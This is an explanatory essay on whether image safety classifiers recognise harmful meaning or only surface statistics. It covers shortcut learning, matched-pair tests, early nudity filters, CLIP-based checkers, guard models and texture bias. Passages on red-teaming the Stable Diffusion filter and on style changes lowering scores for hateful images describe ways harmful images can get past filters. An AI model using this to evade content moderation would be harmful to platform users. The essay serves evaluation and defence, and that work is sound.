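# Whether image safety classifiers recognize harmful meaning or only surface statistics of photographs

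## What would it mean for a classifier to recognize harm?

An image safety classifier is a model that takes an image and outputs a verdict or score for harmful content such as sexual material, violence or hate. Platforms run these classifiers on uploads, and companies that offer image generators run them on generated images to stop unsafe ones from reaching users. Many classifiers were trained mainly on photographs. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared five popular classifiers on about 10,000 images, and three of the five had been trained only on real-world images. A classifier that judges a photograph correctly may therefore have learned what makes the picture harmful, or only the colors and textures that harmful photographs happen to share.

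Suppose a platform prohibits images that degrade people for their religion, and a user posts three versions of one scene to mock members of a religious group. The first is a photograph of a jeering crowd around a man in the group's religious dress, whom they have forced to scrub the pavement on his knees. The second is a copy of the photograph in black ink. The third is a cartoon in which every figure is a cat, with the kneeling cat still wearing the man's hat and coat and the others still laughing. A detector that applies the rule should flag all three. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) takes the view that replacing the people in a hateful scene with animals preserves the message as long as a viewer can still recognize the stereotype, because setting, clothing, props and interactions carry much of the message. A policy may treat drawings more leniently than photographs, but a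 detector could still recognize the harm in drawings that the policy allows.

### Three levels on which a verdict can rest

The lowest level is surface statistics, which are patterns in the pixels, such as color, local texture and noise, that a program can compute without knowing what the image depicts. The middle level is depicted content, which is the objects, people and actions in the image (a kneeling man, a brush, people laughing). The top level is harmful meaning, which is whatever makes the image harmful under a stated policy. In the example, the harmful meaning is the humiliation of a man for his religion, which no single object in the scene shows by itself.

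Scholars of images have long made similar distinctions. *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) draws on Roland Barthes's distinction between what a picture literally shows and what it connotes in a culture, and on Erwin Panofsky's three steps from basic visual elements, through familiar symbols, to the worldview behind a work. *Seeing the Intangible* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2023) compares seven such schemes and finds that they share a low tier of colors, edges and textures and a middle tier of objects, people and places, but differ on what belongs in the top tier. The survey puts actions in the top tier, though it notes that viewers largely agree about them. For safety classification, actions fit better with depicted content, since one can report that a man is kneeling without consulting any policy.

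People don't fully agree on which images are harmful. When three *UnsafeBench* researchers labeled images as safe, unsafe or unusable, their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. The standard for scoring a classifier is therefore somewhat uncertain, and more so for hate than for, say, the presence of a gun.

Whether an image is harmful depends on more than what it depicts. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give the example of the caption "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The caption and the picture are each harmless, but together they make an insult. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) describes the same difficulty in memes generally, where one phrase, symbol or facial expression can determine whether the whole meme is hateful. An image may also depict something terrible and still be acceptable. The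 written policies that Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) use in *SafetyPairs* prohibit content that demeans people for their religion but allow educational material and discussion of historical events, so the photograph of the kneeling man could be legitimate in a lesson on persecution. Models may handle this level of meaning worst. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) proposes that vision-language systems tend to favor a literal, visually plausible reading over a symbolic one.

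The three versions of the pavement scene show that these levels can change separately. The ink drawing changes the surface statistics and little else. The cat cartoon also changes part of the depicted content, because it contains no people, but it keeps the meaning.

### Why a high score on photographs does not settle the matter

Most classifiers first pass the image through an encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Four of the five classifiers in *UnsafeBench* build on CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, which its developers trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. A conventional safety classifier adds a small component that converts the image's embedding into a verdict. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text together and answers in text, so a user can ask it whether a picture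 breaks a written rule. Neither design represents surface details separately from content. The same embedding can reflect both the grain of a photograph and the presence of a kneeling figure, and training favors whatever distinguishes the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

Researchers usually score the resulting verdicts with a handful of measures. Recall is the share of harmful images that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are harmful, and the F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

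F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but one number is rarely enough to judge a classifier. In the hate category of *UnsafeBench*, Q16, a CLIP-based classifier, missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI VLM, missed 14.4% of the hateful images but wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V thus had higher recall (about 86% against 69%) but lower F1 (0.42 against 0.53).

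All these measures count right and wrong verdicts, but a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but at least three rules would have worked on them. It could have judged by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. As long as the test images come from the same source as the training images, adding more of them won't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between shape and corner, performance fell to random guessing because the network had learned location. Geirhos and colleagues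 call such a rule a shortcut, meaning one that works on familiar data but fails when conditions change.

Real photographs contain shortcuts too. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) proposed that a network can perform well on unseen images without having learned any high-level concept because training and test photographs share superficial cues. To test this, they removed some of the spatial frequencies (the fine and coarse patterns of light and dark that make up an image) from small pictures of house numbers and everyday objects. This changed the statistics of the pixels but left the objects recognizable to people. Networks trained on one version of the pictures did worse on the others, with gaps in accuracy of up to 28%. Increasing the depth from 92 layers to 200 barely helped.

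Those networks are old, but the problem persists. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that conventionally trained networks attend to the background behind a bird rather than to the bird. *PragMatch* (2026) cites work in which VLMs answered questions about diagrams better than chance with the diagrams removed.

For a safety classifier, the equivalent might be a collection in which the violent photographs are mostly dim and blurred and the harmless ones bright and sharp. A network could score well on it by measuring blur. Exposing this reliance on blur requires a distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model learned from and the images people use it on. *UnsafeBench* contains a natural shift, since its AI-generated images are noisier and more complex than its real-world images and differ in style and layout. But such a shift can reveal a weakness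 without identifying it, because the new images may differ in content as well as appearance.

### Two tests on matched pairs

The remedy is a matched pair of images that differ in only one respect. In an invariance test, the images differ in style but not in meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. The photograph of the kneeling man and its ink copy are one such pair. In a sensitivity test, the images differ only in the harmful element, so the verdict should change. For example, an editor could give everyone in the crowd a brush, put them on their knees beside the man and turn the jeers into smiles. The street, clothing and light would barely change, but the picture would now show neighbors cleaning a pavement.

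Both tests have precedents in the testing of language software. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests alter a sentence in ways that should not change the output, and its directional expectation tests alter it in ways that should move the output in a known direction. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed 20.8% of the tests in which the researchers swapped one place name for another, and 34.6% of those in which they added an insult, which should not have raised the sentiment score. As Racharak et al. (2025) point out in *Test It Before You Trust It*, CheckList tests whether two answers stand in the right relation to each other, not whether one answer is correct. This requires no access to the model's internals, which matters when the classifier is a commercial product.

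Kiela and colleagues applied the sensitivity test to harm detection in the same year. They looked for "benign confounders" for hateful memes, which are minimal replacements of the image or caption that make the meme harmless. Replacing the skunk with roses would be an example. Helbling and colleagues later did the same with images alone, using an image editor to remove only the feature that violated the policy, and produced 1,510 pairs. Pairs also distinguish three kinds of error, in which a classifier calls both images safe, calls both unsafe, or swaps the two labels.

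Neither test can replace the other. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that deep networks are too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to many that are relevant. Fixing the first fault can make the second worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers made robust to tiny, meaningless pixel changes were easier to fool with changes that did alter the correct answer. Tiny pixel changes are very different from a change of artistic style, so the result may not carry over directly, but it is still a reason to distrust a developer who reports only the invariance test.

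Editing an image can test whether a classifier recognizes harm only if the edit preserves the harmful meaning. If a drawing leaves out the jeering faces in a photograph, it loses some of that meaning, and a classifier that passes it has not made a mistake. Qu and colleagues turned 40 photographs into oil paintings and grids, then discarded variations whose content had changed, which left only 17 of the originals. Helbling and colleagues rejected 72% of their edits in an automatic check, then 23% of the rest by eye.

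### Retention

The outcome of an invariance test on harmful images fits into one number, retention:

retention = harmful images flagged in both forms ÷ harmful images flagged as photographs

In a hypothetical test, an artist redraws 100 harmful photographs. A classifier flags 90 of the photographs and 50 of the drawings made from those 90. Retention is 50 ÷ 90, or about 56%. The calculation excludes the ten photographs that the classifier missed, because there was no correct verdict to keep. Qu and colleagues likewise measure robustness by altering only images that a classifier had judged correctly.

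Because retention leaves out the photographs a classifier misses, it can be high even when recall is low. A classifier that flags just 10 of the 100 photographs, and all 10 of the matching drawings, has a retention of 100% and a recall of 10%. Retention also depends on the cut-off that turns a score into a verdict. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 may leave the verdict unchanged while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses it, so it is useful to compare the scores as well. In one matched pair from *AnimalFarm*, Q16 gave a hateful caricature of a person a score of 0.734 and its cat counterpart 0.342, a large drop. However, Chu and colleagues chose that pair because the verdict had changed, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

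The most serious flaw is that a classifier can reach perfect retention by flagging everything, since its detection rate is 100% on both photographs and drawings. On a test set that is half harmful, its F1 score is a passable 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Harmless controls reveal the problem, because its false positive rate is also 100%. The controls need to include drawings as well as photographs, or the test would not detect a classifier that flags every ink drawing.

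The table applies four invented rules to the pavement scene, assuming that each of them flags the original photograph.

| Rule the classifier follows | Ink copy (should be flagged) | Cat cartoon (should be flagged) | Crowd joins in the cleaning (should pass) | Drawing of a market (should pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every image | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Flag the colors and grain typical of violent street photographs | passed | passed | flagged | passed |
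| Flag any person kneeling on a pavement | flagged | passed | flagged | passed |
| Flag the degradation of people for their religion | flagged | flagged | passed | passed |

The third rule applies to drawings as well as photographs, so its retention on drawings would be excellent even though it relies on depicted content rather than harm. Only the cartoon and the cleaning scene reveal this. One way to avoid crediting such a rule is to use the scoring in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which counts a model as consistent on a group of near-identical inputs only if it gets every one right. The first three rules fail that standard on the table's four columns, and a classifier that guessed at random would meet it one time in sixteen.

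On this account, saying that a classifier "recognizes meaning" is a claim about its behavior across many such tests. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a cautious default from animal psychology, which is not to credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. How much a passed test should count is debatable. When Jo and Bengio trained their networks on all versions of the pictures at once, the gap between versions closed, yet they doubted that the networks had learned the concepts. A safety classifier trained on ink drawings might likewise pass tests on ink drawings and fail them on watercolors. Good results in a style that its developers kept out of training are better evidence, and good results in several such styles are better still. The claim can therefore be true to a degree, and true for one kind of harm but not another. For example, a classifier might keep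 nearly all its verdicts on nudity when the images are paintings, but only half of its verdicts on humiliation when they are drawings.

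## How do image safety classifiers reach a verdict?

The earliest filters detected only nudity, and their designers wrote many of the rules by hand. Anyone who read the code could see exactly which pixel properties had produced a verdict. Today's classifiers learn their rules from examples, so researchers need experiments to find out what they rely on. The old filters are still relevant because they show how well a program can classify photographs using little more than surface statistics.

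### Skin, limbs and patches

In 1996 Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, in *Finding Naked People*, described a filter with two stages. The first stage marks pixels that could be skin. Skin gets its color from blood and melanin, which restricts it to a narrow range of hues, and it has little texture. The program converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel (R, G and B) into two measures of color that hardly change with brightness:

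Rg = log R − log G

By = log B − (log G + log R) ÷ 2

The program marks a pixel as skin if the two measures together fall in the range for skin and the brightness around the pixel varies little. If the marked area covers at least 30% of the image, the second stage searches it for a body. It finds strips with roughly parallel edges, joins strips of similar width into possible limbs, and tries to combine these into a pair of hips or a trunk with two thighs. If it succeeds, the program flags the image.

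The filter flagged 52% of 138 pictures of naked people and 3.4% of 1,401 other pictures. In *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes*, Forsyth and Fleck (1999) ran a larger test, in which it flagged 43% of 565 nudes and 4% of 4,289 controls. The skin stage, which checks color and smoothness, flagged 79% of the nudes and 11% of the controls on its own. The ratio of those two percentages, which they call the response ratio, was 7.0. The limb stage, which checks body shape in the images flagged by the skin stage, had a ratio of only 1.4. The filter thus separated nudes from other pictures mostly by color and smoothness, and only a little by body shape.

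The false alarms fit that explanation. The full filter flagged 12 of 20 photographs from a stock collection of desserts and 8 of 20 from a collection of caverns, which contained skin-like colors and elongated shapes. The results may not hold for everyone's skin. Fleck and Forsyth acknowledge in *Naked People Skin Filter* that their test images were mostly of white women, although they used extra pictures to tune the filter for other people.

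Ten years later Google was using a descendant of this approach in its image search. Rowley, Jing and Baluja, in *Large Scale Image-Based Adult-Content Filtering*, computed 27 numbers for each image, including the amount of skin color, the number of straight lines (to rule out wooden doors) and the number of faces. A standard learning method then used these numbers to separate pornographic images from harmless ones. Another number measured the variety of brightness levels, because icons and other artificial images tend to contain fewer of them. Looking like a photograph could therefore count as evidence that an image was pornographic.

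At one setting, the Google filter caught roughly half of the pornographic images and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. At another, it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 35%. Only 1,331 of the 51,960 test images were pornographic, so the first setting produced about 5,000 false alarms and fewer than 700 correct detections. Rowley and colleagues also stated that their algorithms could not detect pornography in grayscale or cartoon form.

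A later group of filters dropped the rules about skin and limbs. *Bag-of-visual-words models for adult image classification and filtering* (2008) adapted a method from object recognition. The program describes many small patches of each image and sorts similar patches into types, called visual words. It then counts how often each type occurs, ignoring where the patches were. Cutting a photograph into tiles and shuffling them would leave the counts almost the same.

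In *Filtering adult image content with topic models*, Lienhart and Hauke (2009) counted how often each of 500 visual words appeared in an image, condensed the counts into 50 numbers, and gave each new image the label of the most similar training images. Their filter caught 92.7% of pornographic images and wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless ones. With grayscale images, it caught 90.8% and wrongly flagged 2%. Color made a bigger difference in *A Bag-of-Features Approach Based on Hue-SIFT Descriptor for Nude Detection*, by Lopes, de Avila and colleagues. Their patch-based classifier was right 84.6% of the time with color information and 64.8% without it, though the study used only 180 images.

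Lienhart and Hauke's filter never had to tell a nude from a woman in a swimsuit, which made their test easier. The harmless images came from 17 categories such as airplanes, forests, streets and faces. To limit the staff's exposure to pornography, the researchers tuned the filter on pictures of bikini models, then replaced those pictures with pornographic ones for the final test. The filter separated the bikini pictures from the 17 harmless categories about as well as it later separated the pornography, so its high score may be due more to how different the categories look than to nudity.

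Surface statistics are less predictive when the target is less tied to a color or texture. In *Global Image Properties Predict Ratings of Affective Pictures*, Redies, Grebenkina and colleagues (2020) studied five collections of pictures that volunteers had rated for pleasantness and emotional intensity. Using 13 properties, including color, symmetry and the density of edges, a program distinguished high ratings from low ones with 58% to 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance. The properties explained between 6% and 20% of the variation in ratings.

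Redies and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a program could distinguish disturbing pictures from neutral ones with 70% accuracy using only the strength of their coarse and fine patterns. When the experimenters swapped these patterns between the two groups, people's ratings did not change, which suggests that the patterns predicted the ratings but did not influence them. A network trained to reproduce such ratings would still benefit from using the patterns as a shortcut, much as the network in the first section used location to tell stars from moons.

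### Networks trained from scratch

NudeNet, a free nudity detector, belongs to the simplest of the present families. Its developers trained a convolutional network, which passes an image through many layers of small learned filters, on about 160,000 images. The network turns an image x into a number f(x), and a standard function squeezes that number into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f(x)))

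In training, a typical binary classifier receives a penalty of −log p for an explicit image and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the score it gives the image. The program adjusts all the filters step by step to reduce the total penalty. Because the penalty depends only on the score and the label, two rules that give the same scores on the training images receive the same penalty, even if one depends on the presence of a naked body and the other on the lighting that pornographers prefer.

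Qu and colleagues list NudeNet's training images as real-world, meaning that no AI model generated them. The collection has categories for drawings and hentai (pornography in the style of Japanese animation), so not all the images were photographs. An automatic process assigned the labels, and the network may have learned some of that process's errors.

A filter may fail to block explicit drawings even if its training set included drawings. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) examined a similar network that scores images separately for "porn", "hentai", "sexy", "drawings" and "neutral". The filtering rule they tested blocks an image only when the "porn" score exceeds 0.7. An explicit cartoon with a high "hentai" score and a low "porn" score would pass, even though the network classified it correctly.

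### Classifiers built on CLIP

Training a whole network takes many labeled images, and few people want to label violent or sexual ones. Many developers instead leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged and train only the small component that produces the verdict. In the simplest version, that component multiplies each number in the embedding z by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score:

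p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

Here w·z is the weighted sum and b is a constant. Training changes only w and b. MultiHeaded, one of the classifiers in *UnsafeBench*, has five such components, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its developers trained it on 800 AI-generated images. Qu and colleagues found that it did better on generated images than on real-world ones, as its training data would suggest, while NudeNet did better on real-world images.

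The detector from LAION, an organization that publishes very large collections of web images, replaces the single weighted sum with a small network of three layers. LAION trained it on about 242,000 examples from its own collections but did not say how it chose them. The audit by Leu and colleagues suggests that the detector learned from these examples to associate people, especially women, with unsafe content. It wrongly flagged only one of 11,685 harmless pictures without people. On a collection of harmless web pictures with people, it flagged 7.5%, and the rate was 17.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. Many of the women were playing sports, eating or posing for a camera.

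Leu and colleagues then mapped which pixels had contributed most to the wrong verdicts and found that some belonged to women's faces. The audit shows that a widely used classifier relies on a shortcut. A woman's face is depicted content rather than a surface statistic, but it is still the wrong reason to call a picture explicit. The audit could not measure how many explicit images the classifier misses, because the researchers had no suitable set of them.

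The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, needs no labeled images at all. CLIP's text encoder can turn a word such as "nudity" into an embedding close to those of matching pictures. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the procedure from the published code. After the generator makes an image, CLIP's image encoder produces its embedding z. The checker compares z with 17 stored concept embeddings c₁ to c₁₇, using the cosine similarity:

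cos(z, c) = (z·c) ÷ (|z| × |c|)

The bars denote the length of each list of numbers, treated as an arrow. The similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The checker blocks an image if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. If the image is close to any of three further concepts, all depictions of children, the checker lowers the other thresholds.

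A small example with invented numbers shows how style can enter the verdict. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of numbers, with no neat division of labor between them, but suppose there were only three. The first two reflect what a picture shows, and the third is positive for photographs and negative for drawings. A photograph has the embedding (2, 2, 1), its ink copy has (2, 2, −1), and the stored concept is (2, 1, 2). All three have length 3, so the similarities to the concept are:

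photograph: (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) ÷ (3×3) = 8 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.89

ink copy: (2×2 + 2×1 − 1×2) ÷ (3×3) = 4 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44

With a threshold of 0.6, the checker blocks the photograph and passes the copy, although both have the same numbers for what the picture shows. If the stored concept were (2, 1, 0), with zero in the third place, both similarities would be about 0.89 and the checker would block both images. The encoder preserves the content in either case, but the verdict on the copy depends on whether the concept's embedding also points towards photographs.

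CLIP's associations can produce strange results in such a checker. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15. When they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. The developers acknowledged to them that the filter was far from perfect.

Q16, the classifier from the previous section that had the best F1 score on hateful images, combines words with labeled pictures. Its developers started with the embeddings of two sentences, along the lines of "This image is positive" and "This image is negative". They then adjusted the two embeddings until they matched the labels in a collection of 2,941 real-world images with ratings for how moral or immoral the pictures were. If n is the adjusted negative embedding and q the positive one, Q16 calls an image unsafe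 when

cos(z, n) > cos(z, q)

If all the embeddings have length 1, this is the same as checking whether z·(n − q) is greater than zero. Q16 therefore also computes a weighted sum, with n − q as the weights. It differs from a component like MultiHeaded's mainly in where the weights come from. Neither can use a distinction that CLIP has left out of the embedding, so two pictures of a crowd around a kneeling man will get nearly the same score if their embeddings are nearly the same. A later section covers how well CLIP handles paintings and drawings, which depends largely on its training data.

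### Guard models and written policies

The classifiers so far have fixed rules, and a platform that changes its policy has to train them again or replace their concepts. A guard model is a VLM that developers have trained or instructed to judge images against a policy in plain language. A developer who wants a score can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to two possible answers:

score = P(unsafe) ÷ (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

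In principle, changing the policy can then change the verdict on the same image. But the image still passes through an encoder first, and LLaVA, one of the open models that Qu and colleagues tested, uses CLIP's. A detail that the encoder loses is as hard for LLaVA to recover as for Q16.

The wording of the request also affects the result. In *UnsafeBench*, GPT-4V had an overall F1 of 0.61 when Qu and colleagues asked it only to classify an image as safe or unsafe. The score rose to 0.68 when they added definitions of the harmful categories, and to 0.71 when they also told the model to forget its own definition of unsafe images. Classifying 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes, which helps explain why researchers at the time preferred smaller classifiers.

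Specialized guard models let users change the written policy only in limited ways. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard has 14 fixed categories of harm, the research model LlavaGuard has nine, and Google's ShieldGemma has six. Users can switch off categories in Llama Guard and LlavaGuard, but adding one to Llama Guard requires more training, and LlavaGuard does not allow additions.

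To test whether such models follow the policy they are given, Piao and colleagues had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. None of the images were unsafe under the most permissive policy, while 59% were unsafe under the strictest, including a picture of a couple embracing. Guard models that did well under the policy they had learned in training did much worse under unfamiliar ones, and often lost some of their general ability to follow instructions. They had apparently taken another shortcut by learning which images one set of annotators rejected, which no longer works when the policy changes.

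A model may go wrong before it considers the policy. When Piao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, to describe harmful pictures, it tended to leave out the explicit details, which they attribute to its safety training. They collected about 100,000 harmful images from the internet for their own guard model and had a more permissive language model restore the missing details to the descriptions. They trained the guard model on those descriptions before asking it for verdicts.

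Guard models that are given a written policy do not necessarily recognize hate better than classifiers without one. On the hateful images of *UnsafeBench*, Piao and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.24 for ShieldGemma 2 and 0 for Llama Guard, which correctly flagged none of them. Q16 had scored 0.53 in the original *UnsafeBench* study. Some of the guard models' misses may come from differences between a model's policy and the benchmark's definitions.

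### What a classifier covers

Commercial services usually disclose less about their training than researchers do, but their documentation sometimes states what the product leaves out. The December 2023 version of Clarifai's *Image Moderation Classifier* is a convolutional network with five labels: drug, explicit, gore, suggestive and safe. Clarifai writes that the training data "heavily relies on real life imagery" and that the model is weaker on harmful cartoons and hentai. The model has no label for hate and must divide all the probability among its five labels, so a hateful caricature with no blood, drugs or nudity belongs under "safe". A score of 99% safe for that caricature would not show whether the network had recognized anything in it.

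A service may also deliberately exclude some kinds of depiction. The documentation for Hive's *Visual Moderation* describes a classifier with many components, each with its own definition. The main component for sexual content covers drawings, paintings and diagrams as well as photographs. Another, for "realistic" sexual content, passes nudes in classical paintings and sculptures but flags animated pornography and obscene doodles. The component that detects bras covers only photographs. A nude in a classical painting should get opposite verdicts from the first two components, and both would be correct by Hive's definitions. Anyone who tests the service on oil paintings needs to report which component they used.

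Coverage varies just as much among the free classifiers:

| Classifier | Harm it covers | Does it cover hate? |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Nudity and explicit sexual images | No |
| LAION's detector | Mainly nudity and sexual images | No |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | Sexual images | No |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images | Yes |
| Q16 | "Morally negative" images, such as harm, inequality and degradation | Yes, judging by its training images |

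Rando and colleagues found by experiment that Stable Diffusion's checker did not block violence or gore. They then recovered the words behind its 17 concepts, which the developers had published only as lists of numbers. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, which explained the gap. Qu and colleagues left categories that a classifier did not cover blank in their results instead of counting every miss as an error. Q16 does not cover sexual images, and researchers often run it with NudeNet and reject an image if either one flags it. That combination had an F1 of 0.67 on the categories it covered.

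If NudeNet passes the cat cartoon from the previous section, we learn nothing about whether it understands cartoons, because it would pass the original photograph too. A miss by MultiHeaded on a hateful drawing is harder to interpret. MultiHeaded has a component for hate, so the miss is a real error, but that component had to learn every form of hate from a share of just 800 images. It may have failed because of the drawing's style, or because its training images included no example of that kind of hate. Its verdict on a matching photograph would help distinguish the two.

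## Do image recognition networks rely on texture or shape?

Most of what researchers know about the cues image recognition networks use comes from tests on pictures of ordinary objects such as cats, clocks and trucks. People agree on what those pictures show, so wrong answers are easy to count. Many safety classifiers use encoders of the same designs as the networks tested. For about seven years, the standard account was that networks rely on texture while people rely on shape. Since 2025, several studies have disputed that account, and newer encoders behave differently from the networks it described.

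### A cat with an elephant's skin

The standard account goes back to Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They compared people with four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 classes. They first removed texture by reducing photographs of objects to black silhouettes or thin outlines. The networks did much worse than people on both. However, the training data contained no silhouettes, so the networks could have done worse because the images were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture.

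The researchers therefore made images that looked more natural but gave contradictory evidence. They started with 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories, all on white backgrounds, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. All four networks classified every one of these correctly. A technique called style transfer then combined a photograph with a texture in three steps:

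1. A trained network processes the photograph of a cat, and the program records which filters respond at which places. This captures the layout of the picture.
2. The network processes the elephant skin, and the program records which filters tend to respond together, wherever in the picture that happens. This captures the texture.
3. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image, a little at a time, until it matches both records.

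The result is a cat with gray, wrinkled skin. The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. Their analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, then a burst of visual noise meant to cut short further processing. They then had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. The instructions asked only which object they saw. People identified the wrinkled cat as a cat, while ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

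Shape bias summarizes the answers to all the images:

shape bias = answers matching the shape ÷ (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks scored 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9%.

The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, and there can be many of them. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report the full breakdown for their own ResNet-50. It chose the shape's category for 11.7% of cue-conflict images, the texture's category for 48.4% and some other category for 39.9%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%, even though it chose the shape's category for only 11.7% of the images.

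### Training on images with useless texture

The networks' preference for texture could have come from their design or from the photographs they were trained on. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet called Stylized-ImageNet. They used a faster kind of style transfer to repaint each photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Two photographs of lemurs could now have the textures of a seascape and a charcoal portrait. Texture no longer predicted the class, so a network had to rely on other features.

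An ordinary ResNet-50 had the correct class among its top five predictions for 92.9% of normal photographs but only 16.4% of the stylized ones. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, the same architecture reached 79.0% on stylized images and still reached 82.6% on normal photographs, although it had been trained on ImageNet first. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. It was also more accurate on images with noise, low contrast and most other distortions, but not on blurred images.

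After training on the style-transferred images, the network's first guess was correct for 60.2% of normal photographs, down from 76.1%. Training on both collections and finishing on normal photographs raised this to 76.7%. Because the network's design had not changed, the experiment shows that the training images were responsible for much of the texture bias. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned shape the way people know it, because style transfer produced both the training images and the test images. The researchers used a different style transfer method for each set to reduce this problem.

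### Patches and crops

Two members of the same group showed that a network can classify photographs fairly well without using overall shape. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets, which are related to the visual-word filters in the previous section. A BagNet scores each small patch of an image separately for every class, then averages the scores, ignoring where the patches are. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels in images of 224 by 224, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes 87.6% of the time.

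Because BagNets only add up evidence from patches, the researchers could see which patches counted most. Many photographs of the tench, a large freshwater fish, show an angler holding the catch, and the BagNets often recognized the tench by the angler's fingers. An image of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a complete bicycle. If the people in the pavement scene changed places, so that a member of the crowd was kneeling and the man in religious dress was laughing, a BagNet's score would hardly change.

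BagNets show that local details are enough to do well on ImageNet, but ordinary networks may not work the same way. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16, an older network, behaves much like a BagNet. When they scrambled images while preserving local patterns, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks combined more information from distant parts of an image. Stylized-ImageNet is much harder to classify from small patches. A BagNet with 9-by-9-pixel patches reached 70.0% on ImageNet, but when Geirhos and colleagues trained the same design on Stylized-ImageNet, it reached only 10.0% on the stylized images.

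Hermann and colleagues traced part of the texture bias to how training images are cropped. Developers usually train a network on random crops of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of it. Such a crop often cuts off most of an object's outline but keeps its fur or paint. With center crops instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. The researchers then used larger random crops, distorted the colors of some training images, and added blur and noise. Together with longer training, these changes raised shape bias to 62.2% without any stylized images, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. In this case the network did recognize more shapes, naming the shape in 38.3% of the cue-conflict images instead of 11.7%.

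Later attempts to reduce texture bias have had mixed success. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022) tested a range of published methods with stricter statistics and found that some made no significant difference.

### What happens when a cue is missing

A cue-conflict test shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture indicate different objects. In ordinary photographs, both indicate the same object, and a network may need a cue there that it would not follow in a conflict. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and criticize the original experiment on three grounds. First, the texture pictures also contained color and pieces of outline. Second, style transfer spread the texture across both the object and the background, so texture took up more space than shape. Third, people answered by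 clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

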